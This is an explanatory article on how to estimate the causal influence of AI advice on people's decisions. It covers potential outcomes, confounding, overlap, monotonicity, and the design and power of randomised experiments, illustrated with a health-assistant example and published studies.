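# Estimating how people would have acted under advice an AI never gave

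## Why the response to other advice is never observed

An AI advisor recommends a course of action that the person is free to take or not. Estimating its influence means comparing what people did after its advice with what the same people would have done after other advice, or after none. Statisticians have worked on such comparisons for about a century, mostly for things like medicines and job-training programmes, and much of what they found also applies to advice. Their main difficulty applies too, because what people would have done otherwise never happens and so can't be observed.

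Suppose a user tells a health assistant that her stomach has hurt for three days. The assistant replies "see a doctor", and the next morning she books an appointment. The company that runs the assistant records only her symptoms, the advice and the booking. This record doesn't show whether she would have booked if the assistant had written "wait", so the company can't tell from it whether the advice made a difference. The June 2026 survey behind Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* found that 15% of US adults use chatbots, as she does, to help decide whether to go to a doctor.

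The company could ask a user what she would have done under other advice, but it couldn't check her answer. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese) reports a Gallup survey from late 2025 in which 14% of recent users of AI health information said that it had led them to skip a visit in the past 30 days. Each of those answers relies on the respondent's own guess about what they would have done without the information, which appointment records cannot confirm.

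The company also cannot observe her response to the other advice by giving it to her next week. By then the pain will have gone, a doctor will have treated it, or she will remember the first reply. Peng Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) illustrates this with a man who had a headache without aspirin yesterday and lost one with aspirin today. Yesterday and today are separate cases, each missing the outcome under the other choice, even though together they look like a complete comparison.

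### Potential decisions

The standard formulation gives each user two *potential decisions*, Y(doctor) and Y(wait), which represent what she would do if the assistant advised her to see a doctor or to wait. Both are defined whichever advice she receives. Each equals 1 if she books an appointment and 0 if she does not. The effect of the advice on her is the difference, Y(doctor) − Y(wait). It equals 1 if she books only when told to see a doctor, 0 if she would do the same either way, and −1 if she books only when told to wait. The log contains only the term for the advice she received.

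Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. The notation, known as *potential outcomes*, is older. Jerzy Neyman used it for randomised experiments in a 1923 thesis, and Donald Rubin extended it to non-randomised data in 1974. In *A Conversation with Donald B. Rubin* (2014), Rubin recalls learning of Neyman's version only in 1990, when an English translation appeared.

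### Bandit feedback

The *context* is what the company knows about the user and the situation before the assistant gives its advice, which here means the symptoms. An *advising rule*, called a policy in technical papers, turns a context into advice, possibly at random. The *logging rule* is the advising rule that produced the records. The *propensity* of a piece of advice is the probability that the logging rule gave it in a given context. If the assistant writes "see a doctor" to one in five users with mild symptoms, the propensity of that advice for a user with mild symptoms is 0.2.

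Computer scientists call this kind of data *bandit feedback*, meaning that it shows the response to the chosen option but not to any other. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler who pulls one arm learns what that arm pays but nothing about the others. The theory goes back to Herbert Robbins in 1952, and later work applied it to stored records. For instance, *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* (Strehl et al., 2010) used the logs of an online advertising company.

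Ordinary supervised learning is much easier, because every training example comes with the right answer. If a photograph is labelled "cat", a programmer can mark "cat" as right and "dog" as wrong, even if the program never guessed "dog". Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, contrast this with the logs of search engines and recommendation systems, which they describe as biased and incomplete. The logs mostly record the options the old system favoured, and they contain no feedback on the options it passed over.

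Researchers can make bandit data from labelled data, which shows exactly what bandit data lacks. For *Boosted Off-Policy Learning* (2022), they trained a rough classifier on a tenth of the examples and had it draw one label at random for each of the others. They then recorded the label drawn, its propensity and the resulting reward. Because the true labels still exist, the researchers can check any estimate against them. No such record exists of what the woman with stomach pain would have done under other advice.

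### A thousand users

Suppose 1,000 people consult the assistant, 600 with mild symptoms and 400 with severe ones. It tells 20% of the mild group and 80% of the severe group to see a doctor, choosing at random within each group, and tells everyone else to wait. In the mild group, 50% of those told to see a doctor book an appointment, compared with 20% of those told to wait. In the severe group, the rates are 90% and 60%. So telling people to see a doctor rather than wait raises the booking rate by 30 percentage points in both groups.

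| Users | Heard "see a doctor" | Of these, booked | Heard "wait" | Of these, booked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild (600) | 120 | 60 (50%) | 480 | 96 (20%) |
| Severe (400) | 320 | 288 (90%) | 80 | 48 (60%) |
| All (1,000) | 440 | 348 (79%) | 560 | 144 (26%) |

An analyst who ignores severity compares only the rates in the bottom row, 348 of 440 and 144 of 560. These differ by 53 percentage points, nearly twice the true effect.

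The surplus comes from who heard what. Severe users make up 73% of the people who heard "see a doctor" and 14% of the people who heard "wait", and severe users book more often whatever the assistant writes. Had it told those 440 people to wait instead, 216 of them would have booked anyway (24 of the mild and 192 of the severe), a rate of 49%. The 560 people who really did hear "wait" booked at a rate of 26%. The two groups were therefore 23 points apart before the advice could do anything. Holland gives the general formula: the raw gap equals the effect plus the difference between what the two groups would have done under "wait". Here that is 53.4 = 30 + 23.4. (He derives it for an effect that is the same for everyone. It works in this example because the average effect is 30 points at both levels of severity.)

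Severity is a *confounder*, a factor that affects both which advice a person gets and what the person then does. The distortion it causes is called *confounding*, and it can reverse a comparison as well as exaggerate it. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) cites a comparison of two kidney-stone treatments with 350 patients each. Keyhole removal succeeded in 83% of cases and open surgery in 78%, yet surgery did better on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Surgery had the lower overall rate because doctors had mostly kept it for large stones, which are harder to cure by either method. Of the small-stone patients, 24% had surgery, compared with 77% of the large-stone patients, which is close to the assistant's 20% and 80%.

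An advisor that can tell who will respond creates a different distortion. *A First Course in Causal Inference* simulates 500 patients and a treatment that lowers their outcome by about half a point on average. When a "perfect doctor" treats only the patients whom the treatment will not harm, the treated patients average 2.2 points higher than the untreated. When a "clueless" doctor decides by coin flip, the difference is −0.55, close to the true average effect. If an AI assistant can predict well which users will take its advice, its log could overstate the advice's effect just as much.

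Real records of advice look much like the invented ones. *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice* (Lewis, Stone and colleagues, 2021) matched hospital records to 3.6 million calls about adults made to an English medical helpline staffed by people. Of the callers whom the helpline sent to an emergency department, 68.6% went within 48 hours. Of those in the self-care group, which includes some who hung up before hearing any advice, 18.2% went. The helpline sent people to hospital because they sounded ill, and many of them would presumably have gone anyway, so the 50-point gap doesn't measure the effect of the advice.

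Counting how often people do as the advisor recommends does not help either. In the invented example, 764 of the 1,000 users "follow" the advice, with 348 booking after "see a doctor" and 416 staying at home after "wait". Most of those 416 would be people who never meant to book. *To what extent do callers follow the advice given* (Nakubulwa, Greenfield and colleagues, 2022) found that compliance in London's helpline records was highest among callers given self-care advice, 83% of whom had no further contact with an urgent service. But 54% of callers referred to a GP or other local service also had no further contact on record. Many people do nothing whatever the advice, so an advisor that recommends doing nothing will look persuasive.

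### Why averages are within reach

No method can determine how a particular user would have acted under the advice they didn't receive, but the average effect across users can be estimated. A full table of potential decisions would have a row for each of the 1,000 users and a column for each of the two pieces of advice. The log fills only one cell in each row, so the difference between the two cells is unknown for every user. The average effect is the mean of these differences, which equals the difference between the two column means. A fair sample of each column is enough to estimate its mean, even if no row is complete.

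Suppose the assistant had flipped a coin to choose each user's advice. About 300 mild and 200 severe users would have received each piece of advice. Of the 500 told "see a doctor", 150 mild and 180 severe users would have booked, or 66%. Of the 500 told "wait", 60 mild and 120 severe users would have booked, or 36%. The gap is the correct 30 points. Apart from chance differences, the coin flip balances severity between the two groups, along with everything nobody recorded, such as whether a user has a car or dislikes her doctor.

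The actual rule assigned advice at random within each severity group, though not with a fair coin, so the comparison is valid within each group. It gives 50% against 20% in one group and 90% against 60% in the other. Averaging the two gaps by group size gives 30 points for all users, and weighting each record according to its propensity gives the same figure. Each row still lacks the user's response to the advice they did not receive. The 30-point figure therefore does not identify which users the advice moved, and conclusions about any one person require further assumptions.

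### The three conditions

Calculating the 30 points from the log relied on features built into the example. *A New Causal Rule Learning Approach to Interpretable Estimation* (2023) lists these features in general form, as three assumptions.

There must be *no unmeasured confounding*, meaning that among users with the same recorded context, the advice a user gets is unrelated to her potential decisions. In symbols, with A for the advice and X for the context, {Y(doctor), Y(wait)} ⊥ A | X. The example meets this condition because the log includes severity and nothing else affected the assistant's choice. If the assistant had also reacted to an alarmed tone, but the log kept only a checklist of symptoms, alarm would distort the comparison just as severity did, and splitting the users by severity would not remove that distortion. The log alone cannot rule this out, because the condition concerns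 the empty cells, but knowing how the system chose the advice can.

Comparing two versions of a tool is more likely to mislead when users choose which one to use. Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues (2026), in *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent*, compared two versions of an AI triage tool made by their employer, a chat and a questionnaire, over 116,890 sessions. Among users who answered a follow-up survey, 34% of chat users intended to follow the recommendation, compared with 29% of questionnaire users. But users had chosen their own version, and only 31% of chat users and 6% of questionnaire users answered the survey. The five-point difference could come from the chat itself, or from differences in who chose each version or who answered the survey.

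The *target rule* is the advising rule whose effect the analyst wants to estimate. *Overlap* means that the logging rule had some chance of giving every piece of advice that the target rule might give in the same context. Comparing "see a doctor" with "wait" among all users therefore requires both propensities to lie strictly between 0 and 1 at each level of severity. If the assistant had told all 400 severe users to see a doctor, the log would have no severe users who heard "wait", and so no data from which to estimate the 60%. A longer log would not help. Swaminathan and Joachims point out that when a logging rule never gives some options, learning can go wrong even with unlimited data.

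An analyst can at least check overlap by looking at the propensities or counting the cases in each cell, but many real tools would probably fail. Marecka and colleagues describe hybrid systems in which a language model handles the conversation and a deterministic algorithm makes the triage decision. If the same answers always lead to the same recommendation, every propensity is 0 or 1.

The remaining condition is that *one user's advice does not influence another user's decision*. Statisticians usually combine this with a requirement that each piece of advice come in a single version, which is easier to meet with a fixed phrase than with free text. If one user's advice can influence another's decision, two potential decisions per user are not enough. *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2025) lets each person's outcome depend on what everybody received. With two possible pieces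 of advice and 1,000 users, each user then has 2 to the power of 1,000 potential decisions.

This can matter even when users don't know one another. Under the logging rule, 492 of the 1,000 users booked an appointment. The rates in the log imply that 660 would have booked if the assistant had told everyone to see a doctor. But if local clinics had only 550 free appointments, 110 of those people would have found none available. The forecast would then be wrong, even though each rate was correct when the assistant sent fewer people.

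## Choosing which comparison to estimate

The 30-point effect in the example compares "see a doctor" with "wait", which may not be the comparison anybody needs. A regulator who fears that the assistant keeps sick people at home wants to know what those people would have done without it. A company about to replace the assistant with a newer model wants to know how total bookings will change, given that most users would hear the same advice from both models. The answers to these questions can be very different, even for the same 1,000 users.

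To see this, add a third potential decision, Y(none), for what each user would do with no advice. Suppose that 30% of the mild group and 80% of the severe group would then book an appointment. (The log can't supply these figures, because the assistant advised everyone.)

| Booking rate if everyone heard | "Wait" | Nothing | "See a doctor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild (600) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Severe (400) | 60% | 80% | 90% |
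| All (1,000) | 36% | 50% | 66% |

Compared with no advice, "see a doctor" raises the booking rate by 16 points and "wait" lowers it by 14, so the rate is 30 points higher with "see a doctor" than with "wait".

Users made 492 bookings with the assistant as it actually ran and would have made 500 with no assistant, so its overall effect on the booking rate is less than one point. With the assistant, 24 fewer mild users and 16 more severe users booked, and these changes mostly cancel out in the total. An analyst who reports a 30-point effect and one who reports almost none could both be right if they are estimating different comparisons.

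Now suppose the newer model advises 10% of mild users and 90% of severe users to see a doctor, where the old one advised 20% and 80%. Only 100 people get different advice, with 60 mild users now hearing "wait" and 40 severe users now hearing "see a doctor". If the advice shifts the chance of booking by 30 percentage points in each group, the mild users make 18 fewer bookings and the severe users make 12 more, for a total of 486. As long as everyone else responds as before, replacing one advising rule with another can affect outcomes only through the users who get different advice.

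Whether AI assistance appears to help depends on what it is compared with. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations on average. But in the 171 results where researchers had also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better by itself, by 0.35 standard deviations on average. The second figure comes from a much smaller set of experiments, which may be unusual in other ways.

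### When users can ask another AI

Users in the "no advice" condition may still get advice, because they can ask another assistant. Suppose 660 of 1,000 users would book an appointment if the assistant told them all to see a doctor, and 500 would with no advice. If half of the comparison group got the same advice from a rival assistant, that group would make 580 bookings. The measured effect would fall from 16 points to 8, even though each user would respond to the advice exactly as before.

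Both figures are legitimate. The 8 points measure what would change if only this assistant disappeared, which is what its maker needs to know. The 16 points measure the effect of AI advice from any assistant, which is closer to what a health ministry would ask about. A single company can't easily measure this second effect, because it can withhold its own advice but not its competitors'. If five similar assistants each ran a withdrawal experiment, all five experiments could find small effects even though the assistants together had a large one.

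A second source also dilutes the effect of advice that users do receive. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models a person who estimates a quantity by averaging her own guess, an advisor's number and, if she consults a personal AI, its number too. She weights each source by how precise she thinks it is. Suppose she trusts the advisor as much as herself and the personal AI twice as much. If the advisor raises its number by 10, her answer rises by 5 when she doesn't ask the personal AI and by 2.5 when she does. If half of all users ask, the average rise is 3.75. An estimate of an advisor's influence can therefore go out of date because more users have started asking a second AI, even if the advisor and its users' trust in it haven't changed.

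People with access to a second AI don't always get an answer from it. Liu and Sinchaisri ran a forecasting game with 69 participants, who saw pre-written recommendations labelled as coming from an "enterprise" AI and a personal one. When both appeared automatically, participants gave weight to each and kept about a third of the weight on their own first guess. In other rounds, they had to type a code within eight or ten seconds to see the personal AI's number. Some didn't try, and others tried but failed. The sample is small and the code requirement is artificial, but experimenters who want to know what "no advice" meant in practice should record whether people obtained other advice.

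### Four ways to respond to a recommendation

*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024, revised November 2026) gives a notation that distinguishes these comparisons. An advising rule f uses the information it has about a case to give one of three outputs: "do" (1), "don't" (0) or no recommendation (∅). Each person then has three potential decisions, D_f(0), D_f(∅) and D_f(1), each either 1 or 0. The eight possible patterns fall into four types.

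| Response type | Decisions after "don't", nothing, "do" | In the health example |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 0, 0, 0 or 1, 1, 1 | Does the same thing whatever the assistant writes |
| Comply | 0, 0, 1 or 0, 1, 1 | Does what the assistant recommends |
| Defy | 1, 0, 0 or 1, 1, 0 | Does the opposite of what it recommends |
| Change | 1, 0, 1 or 0, 1, 0 | Switches if it recommends anything at all |

The *monotonicity* assumption is that D_f(0) ≤ D_f(∅) ≤ D_f(1). In words, a recommendation can move people towards what it recommends but never away from it. This rules out defying and changing. Two facts then describe each person completely: what she does when she gets no recommendation, which McLaughlin and Spiess call her *active decision*, and whether she complies. (Economists also speak of a *complier effect*, which concerns people who use advice because somebody offered it to them.)

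With monotonicity, we can calculate how common each pattern is from the rates in the example. Among mild users, 20% book even after "wait", so they would book regardless. Another 50% don't book even after "see a doctor". The remaining 30% comply with whichever advice they get: 20% book only if the assistant tells them to, and 10% book unless it tells them not to. "See a doctor" can change only the first group's decisions, because the second group would book without any advice.

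Without monotonicity, other mixes of users could produce the same rates. If 5% of mild users did the opposite of whatever they read, 35% would have to comply to produce the same 30-point gap, and the average effect would understate how many people the advice moved. McLaughlin and Spiess think such behaviour is rare unless the rule is bad or the person's incentives are perverse. Their example is a hiring tool that makes recommendations only about bad candidates. A manager who noticed this would treat any recommendation, even "hire", as a reason not to hire. Monotonicity seems a less safe assumption for an assistant that some users actively distrust.

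### Why the response depends on the whole rule

The subscript f in D_f(1) means that a person's response to "do" can depend on the rule that issued it. A user learns nothing about her own stomach from "see a doctor" if an assistant writes it to everyone, but the same advice is alarming if only one user in fifty gets it. Getting no recommendation can also affect what she does. If the assistant usually warns people with worrying symptoms, its silence is reassuring, and she may act differently than she would have if the assistant had never existed. McLaughlin and Spiess add that the response may vary with the interface, the explanation of the rule and the person's experience of using it.

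This limits every forecast about an untried advisor. The figure of 486 bookings for the newer model assumed that the rates in the old model's log would carry over. But the newer model advises half as many mild users to see a doctor, and those users might take the advice more seriously. If 60% of them booked instead of 50%, the total would be 492, the same as under the old model. More records from the old model wouldn't settle this, because the log already has overlap, with both pieces of advice given at both levels of severity, but includes no users who received the advice from the newer model.

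The usual workaround is to assume that each person's active decision and compliance stay the same under all the rules being compared. This is plausible for a small adjustment to a familiar tool, but much less plausible for a new advisor with a different manner, error rate and reputation.

Even a randomised experiment can misestimate the effect of giving a decision maker advice in every case, because her response to the advice may depend on how often she receives it. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) shows this with models of judges who see computer-generated risk scores. In one model, a judge follows the scores more readily the more often she sees them. Suppose she follows a score that contradicts her own view with probability 0.2, plus 0.4 times the share of her cases that come with a score, and that always following the scores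 would raise her detention rate by 50 percentage points. If every case has a score, she follows it with probability 0.6, and detention rises by 30 points. If an experiment shows scores in a random half of her cases, she follows them with probability 0.4, and the experiment finds a rise of only 20 points. In another model, the judge can act on only so many "high risk" flags and becomes less responsive as they accumulate, so the same experiment overstates the effect of showing scores in every case.

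Raji and Liu also simulated such judges with data from a Wisconsin trial, in which one judge saw risk scores only in even-numbered cases. Redistributing the scores among simulated judges changed the estimated effect on decisions by up to ten times for non-white women and hardly at all for white men. Because the simulations assume how judges respond to the scores, they show how large the error could be, not how real judges behave. The trial's researchers had found no influence between cases, but their test reshuffled the order of the cases and kept the share with scores fixed, so it could not have detected an effect of that share.

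Extrapolation sometimes works. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) used data from an online fact-checking experiment and accurately predicted how well people would do under policies outside the data used for the estimates. The policies varied when to automate a decision and when to show people the AI's prediction, all within one task. The result is encouraging for policies similar to those already tried, but it is weaker evidence that extrapolation would work for a new kind of advisor.

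### The hiring experiment

McLaughlin and Spiess compared whole rules with one another in a hiring game, which 1,083 people completed online. Each subject decided whether to hire each of 25 imaginary applicants, some good and some bad, and could earn a $2 bonus if the decision on a randomly drawn applicant was correct. Subjects saw the role each applicant had applied for, while the algorithm received only the applicant's personality type, labelled A to E. All the engineering applicants were good, as were 60% of those for sales and 40% of those for communications. Somebody who knew only the role, or only the personality type, could get 76% of the decisions right.

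The researchers randomly assigned each subject to one of five arms. A control group got no recommendations. The *Predictive* rule gave the most accurate advice that personality type allowed, which was to reject type A and hire everyone else. The *Complementary* rule left out the engineers, on the theory that subjects already knew to hire them, and gave the best advice for the other applicants. This changed only the recommendation for type E, from "hire" to "don't hire". Two other rules, *Triage* and *Complementary Triage*, made no recommendation for types B and C.

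| Arm | Correct decisions | Decisions against the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 69.5% | – |
| Predictive | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Triage | 78.8% | 23.5% |
| Complementary Triage | 80.1% | 28.2% |
| Complementary | 81.6% | 25.6% |

A subject who always followed the Complementary advice would have got 18 of the 25 applicants right, compared with 19 for the Predictive advice. The Complementary advice still led to better decisions because subjects often overrode it for engineers, where they knew better, and gave it more weight for other applicants. Anyone who scored only the recommendations would have chosen the wrong rule.

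Understanding the rule seems to have mattered too. Of the 961 subjects who received recommendations, 376 got at least one question wrong about how their algorithm worked. The other 585 did better with the three more elaborate rules than with the Predictive one, but these 376 did not. This comparison is weaker than the main one, because the researchers didn't assign comprehension at random, and people who answer such questions correctly may be better at the game anyway.

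The data can also be used to check whether people respond to a recommendation in the same way whatever rule produced it. For each personality type, McLaughlin and Spiess found the arm with the most accurate decisions and took the recommendation it had given. If responses don't depend on the rule, a rule assembled from these recommendations should do at least as well as any arm in the experiment. The assembled rule is Triage, which the experiment had already tested and which scored almost three points below Complementary. Chance could explain some of that gap, but we would also expect a gap if people's response to the advice on one applicant depended on the advice about the others.

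### Withholding some of the advice

An experimenter who wants a "no advice" comparison may withhold advice in some cases. Two experiments suggest that this changes how people treat the advice they still get.

In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) asked 1,096 people to estimate, for each of 50 criminal defendants, the risk of breaking the terms of pretrial release. Participants made their own estimate first. In one arm, they then always saw an algorithm's estimate, and they adopted it exactly in 30.5% of the cases where it differed from theirs. In three other arms, they saw it only some of the time and adopted it in 68% to 74% of such cases. The arms also differed in other ways, so frequency may not explain the whole gap. But in the arm that showed advice at random, some participants happened to get more of it than others, and those who got more tended to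 accept a smaller share of it (a correlation of −0.23). Noti and Chen call this a "scarcity effect".

Greater acceptance didn't by itself make people more accurate. On a scale where 1 is perfect, participants who got advice at random moments scored 0.755 and those who always got it scored 0.770. Partial advice did better than constant advice only when an algorithm chose the moments, using the participant's first estimate to judge whether advice would help. Participants in that group scored 0.781.

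The more recent experiment, reported in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), held the quality of the advice constant. Its 455 participants made eight personal-finance decisions with an AI advisor whose recommendations were always sound. One group got advice every time. The other was told in advance that the AI would advise selectively, and on two decisions, chosen at random from the third through the sixth, saw only the message "No advice available." Everyone got advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers measured how many people changed their answer to match it.

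Among participants who rated their own financial skills highly, acceptance was 38.2% after constant advice and 53.3% after selective advice. Among the rest, it was 73.4% after constant advice and 68.1% after selective advice, a drop that could be due to chance. Because this group was about three times as large, the two changes nearly cancel, and an analyst who looked only at the average would conclude that withholding advice had no effect on later acceptance.

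Withholding some advice seems to have preserved self-rated experts' willingness to listen more than it increased it. When their first answer was wrong, experts initially accepted advice at similar rates, 57% under constant advice and 61% under selective advice. Later the rate fell to 41% under constant advice and rose slightly to 67% under selective advice. In an exploratory analysis, selective advice also improved experts' final accuracy relative to everyone else's. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the pattern to the effort of weighing one recommendation after another. Experts reported less of this effort under selective advice, but the study measured it only after the decisions.

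Occasionally withholding an advisor's messages measures the effect of one message from an advisor that people know sometimes doesn't answer. That effect can differ from the effect of the same message from an advisor that always answers, and from the effect of removing the advisor altogether.

### What to count as the outcome

The company could record at least four outcomes for the woman with stomach pain, including whether she did as the assistant advised (agreement), whether she booked an appointment (the decision), whether booking was right for someone with her symptoms (its quality), and how she was a month later (her welfare). Companies tend to have the first two in their logs, but they care, or say they care, about the other two.

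Agreement is the easiest comparison to compute and probably the most misleading. The London helpline records showed that people can appear to comply by doing nothing. More agreement can also go with worse decisions. Of the four groups given advice in the hiring game, the group given Predictive advice went against it least often and made the most mistakes.

Agreement rates also miss partial influence. If someone first estimates a risk at 20%, sees an algorithm's figure of 60% and settles on 40%, an agreement rate counts the advice as rejected. Noti and Chen therefore also measured how far people moved towards the advice as a fraction of the gap between their first estimate and the advice, which is one half in this example.

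Partial influence is harder to see when decisions aren't numbers. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) looked for it in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* by giving 228 US critical-care physicians written cases of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They chose cases in which the right treatment was unclear. For each case, the physicians picked one of 14 to 16 treatment plans, which combined different amounts of fluid with different uses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. A panel of five specialists had rated every plan beforehand. Each physician had AI advice on all cases but one, in one of three formats: a single recommended treatment, a few options to consider, or a few options to avoid.

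Physicians who saw a single recommendation chose a top-rated plan 56.3% of the time. If they had always followed the recommendation, the figure would have been 31.8%. Unaided physicians chose a top-rated plan 47.1% of the time. The nine-point difference between them and physicians who saw a recommendation could be chance (p = 0.077), though the advantage over physicians who saw options to avoid (42.9%) is clearer. So physicians chose better than the mediocre advice they saw, and the advice may have improved their decisions.

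The agreement rate barely reflects this. Physicians who saw the advice chose exactly the recommended plan in 26.8% of decisions, while unaided physicians chose those same plans in 8.0%. By that measure, the advice changed about one decision in five and had no influence on the rest. But Sivaraman and colleagues also counted choices of a neighbouring plan, one step away from the recommendation in either fluids or vasopressors. The share of neighbouring plans rose from 25.5% without advice to 38.8% with it when the advice was poor, but fell from 48.7% to 21.3% when the advice was good. Across all cases the two shifts cancelled out, and the share was 33.3% without advice and 33.2% with it.

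The rise under poor advice is uncertain on its own (p = 0.09), but the difference between the two shifts is too large to be plausibly due to chance. When the advice was poor, plans close to the recommended one were top-rated far more often than plans further away. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that physicians who disagreed with a recommendation reconsidered the case and then adapted the advice into something better. A few participants said this in their comments. Physicians may also have simply thought harder and ended up near the recommendation because the good plans were there. Either way, the advice affected what they did, and a log that recorded only "followed" or "not followed" would not have shown the effect.

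The decision itself, recorded in enough detail, is therefore the better outcome to measure when an overseer wants to know whether an advisor influences people, because measuring it requires no view about what they should have done. Judging whether the influence is good for them does require a standard. In the sepsis study, that standard was the panel's opinion, which Sivaraman and colleagues describe as an imperfect proxy for whether patients would survive.

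Measuring welfare directly avoids the need for a panel but brings other problems. Advice can affect how someone carries out a decision as well as which decision she makes. "See a doctor" might send the woman to a clinic that afternoon instead of the following week. The booking in the log would be the same, but the result for her would be different. Some effects, such as the loss of a skill that people no longer practise, take longer to appear than most experiments last. The decision can also determine whether anyone sees the outcome needed to judge it, a problem known as *selective labels*. If the woman stays at home and recovers, no doctor will record whether she had needed one.

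## Running an experiment on the advice

In the first example, a coin flip balanced the two groups of users on everything, including what nobody had recorded. A company that wants to do this with a real assistant must decide what to randomize: whether a user sees advice, what the advice says, who can use the assistant, or when the assistant sends a message. Each choice lets the company answer a different question, and some need far more participants than others.

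### Whether people see advice

The simplest experiment gives advice to some people and none to others. It identifies the average effect of receiving the advice, compared with whatever people do without it.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment with real money. About 420 people entered a lottery for £97 and decided in advance how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Before deciding, each person was randomly assigned to discuss the decision with ChatGPT, with another participant or with nobody. On average they pledged £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. None of these differences is statistically significant.

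Participants nevertheless rated ChatGPT as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, by about 0.9 standard deviations on each measure. Anyone who had seen only the ratings would have expected ChatGPT to change more decisions.

The result doesn't rule out an effect from the AI advice. The published test statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from a fall in donations of about £10 to a rise of about £1, compared with no advice. So the advice probably didn't make people much more generous, but it could have cut donations by a third.

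The experiment also tested only the advice ChatGPT happened to give these users. When the researchers asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversations with users, it suggested an average of £36.70, almost the same as the human advisors' £35.90. Maier and colleagues think the model adapted to each user's point of view. A model that always recommended giving everything away might have had a very different effect.

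An experimenter who withholds advice in some cases must choose those cases at random. Wolczynski and colleagues did this in their personal-finance experiment. They point out that a real system might withhold advice because it is uncertain or because the task is difficult. The difficulty of the decision would then be a confounder in that system's log.

### What the advice says

An experiment can instead give everyone advice and vary its content. This shows how the effects of the versions differ, but not whether any version does more than no advice. Testing that requires another group that gets no advice, like the control group in the hiring experiment.

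The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, used a substitute for such a group in a trial with 2,302 UK adults. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), each participant talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes in one of nine randomly assigned conditions. In eight of them, participants discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. These eight covered every combination of three changes to the model's instructions: more emphasis on safety, more concrete advice, and access to personal information about the user. In the ninth, participants chatted about a hobby. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked everyone whether they had followed the chatbot's advice, and about 95% replied.

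Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had chatted about a hobby.

The first figure alone is weak evidence of the chatbot's influence. If the chatbot told someone to go to bed earlier and they already planned to, they can truthfully answer yes. Others may answer yes because they misremember or because they think the researchers want to hear it. The same can happen in the hobby group, where a majority also answered yes. The random assignment supports only a claim about the gap between the groups, which is 16 points (95% interval from 10 to 22).

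Even the 16-point gap isn't the effect of advice compared with no advice, because the hobby chatbot also made suggestions, about 0.4 per exchange. If some people acted on those only because of the chatbot, 16 points would be too low. It would be too high if people remember advice about a personal problem better, or find it more embarrassing to admit ignoring it.

Researchers could not ask people who received no advice whether they followed it, which makes a cleaner comparison difficult. They could ask everyone "Have you seen a doctor in the past two weeks?" or, better, look up whether they had. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on participants' own accounts, which faulty memory and the wish to give a good impression can distort.

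Randomisation also guards against confounding only in comparisons between conditions that the researchers assigned. Participants who followed the advice later reported larger gains in well-being than those who didn't, but people who are ready to change their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. The same pattern appeared in the hobby group. Overall, participants who had discussed a problem and those who had discussed a hobby reported about the same well-being at the follow-up.

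The personalisation result comes from a better comparison, because both groups discussed the same kinds of problem and answered the same question. When the model had users' personal information, 77.7% of them said they had followed its advice, compared with 73.6% when it did not. People may be more willing to listen to an advisor that knows about them, or the personalised advice may have been easier to follow or closer to what they already intended to do.

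### How many people a trial needs

The personalisation effect of about 4 points is small enough that chance could easily hide it. A trial's *power* is the probability that it will give a statistically significant result if the effect is real, and researchers usually aim for 80%. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, the number of people needed in each arm is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

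where p₁ and p₂ are the rates in the two arms. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With rates of 0.736 and 0.777, the top of the fraction is 7.84 × (0.194 + 0.173), or 2.88, and the bottom is 0.041², or 0.00168. The answer is about 1,700 people per arm.

The trial had roughly 1,000 people in each group it compared, because each of the three changes applied to half of the 2,046 people who discussed a problem. This design let the researchers use all the participants to test each change, without splitting them into eight small groups. Even so, a trial of this size would detect a true effect of 4.1 points only a little more than half the time. Luettgau and colleagues made no formal power calculation and based the number of participants on similar studies. Their 95% interval for the effect runs from 0.2 to 8 points.

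Low power also makes the significant results less reliable. With 1,000 people per arm, only an estimated difference of about 3.8 points or more counts as significant. If personalisation added 2 points, the trial could have detected the effect only by estimating it at nearly twice its true size or more. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that the effect could be larger in commercial products, which may draw on hundreds of past conversations. That is plausible, but those products personalise differently, and the effect of the kind of personalisation they tested may well be smaller than 4 points.

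Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of people needed. An experiment would need about 130 people per arm to detect the 16-point gap between personal advice and hobby chat, but about 7,400 per arm to detect a 2-point effect. Rare outcomes, such as serious harms, can require far more.

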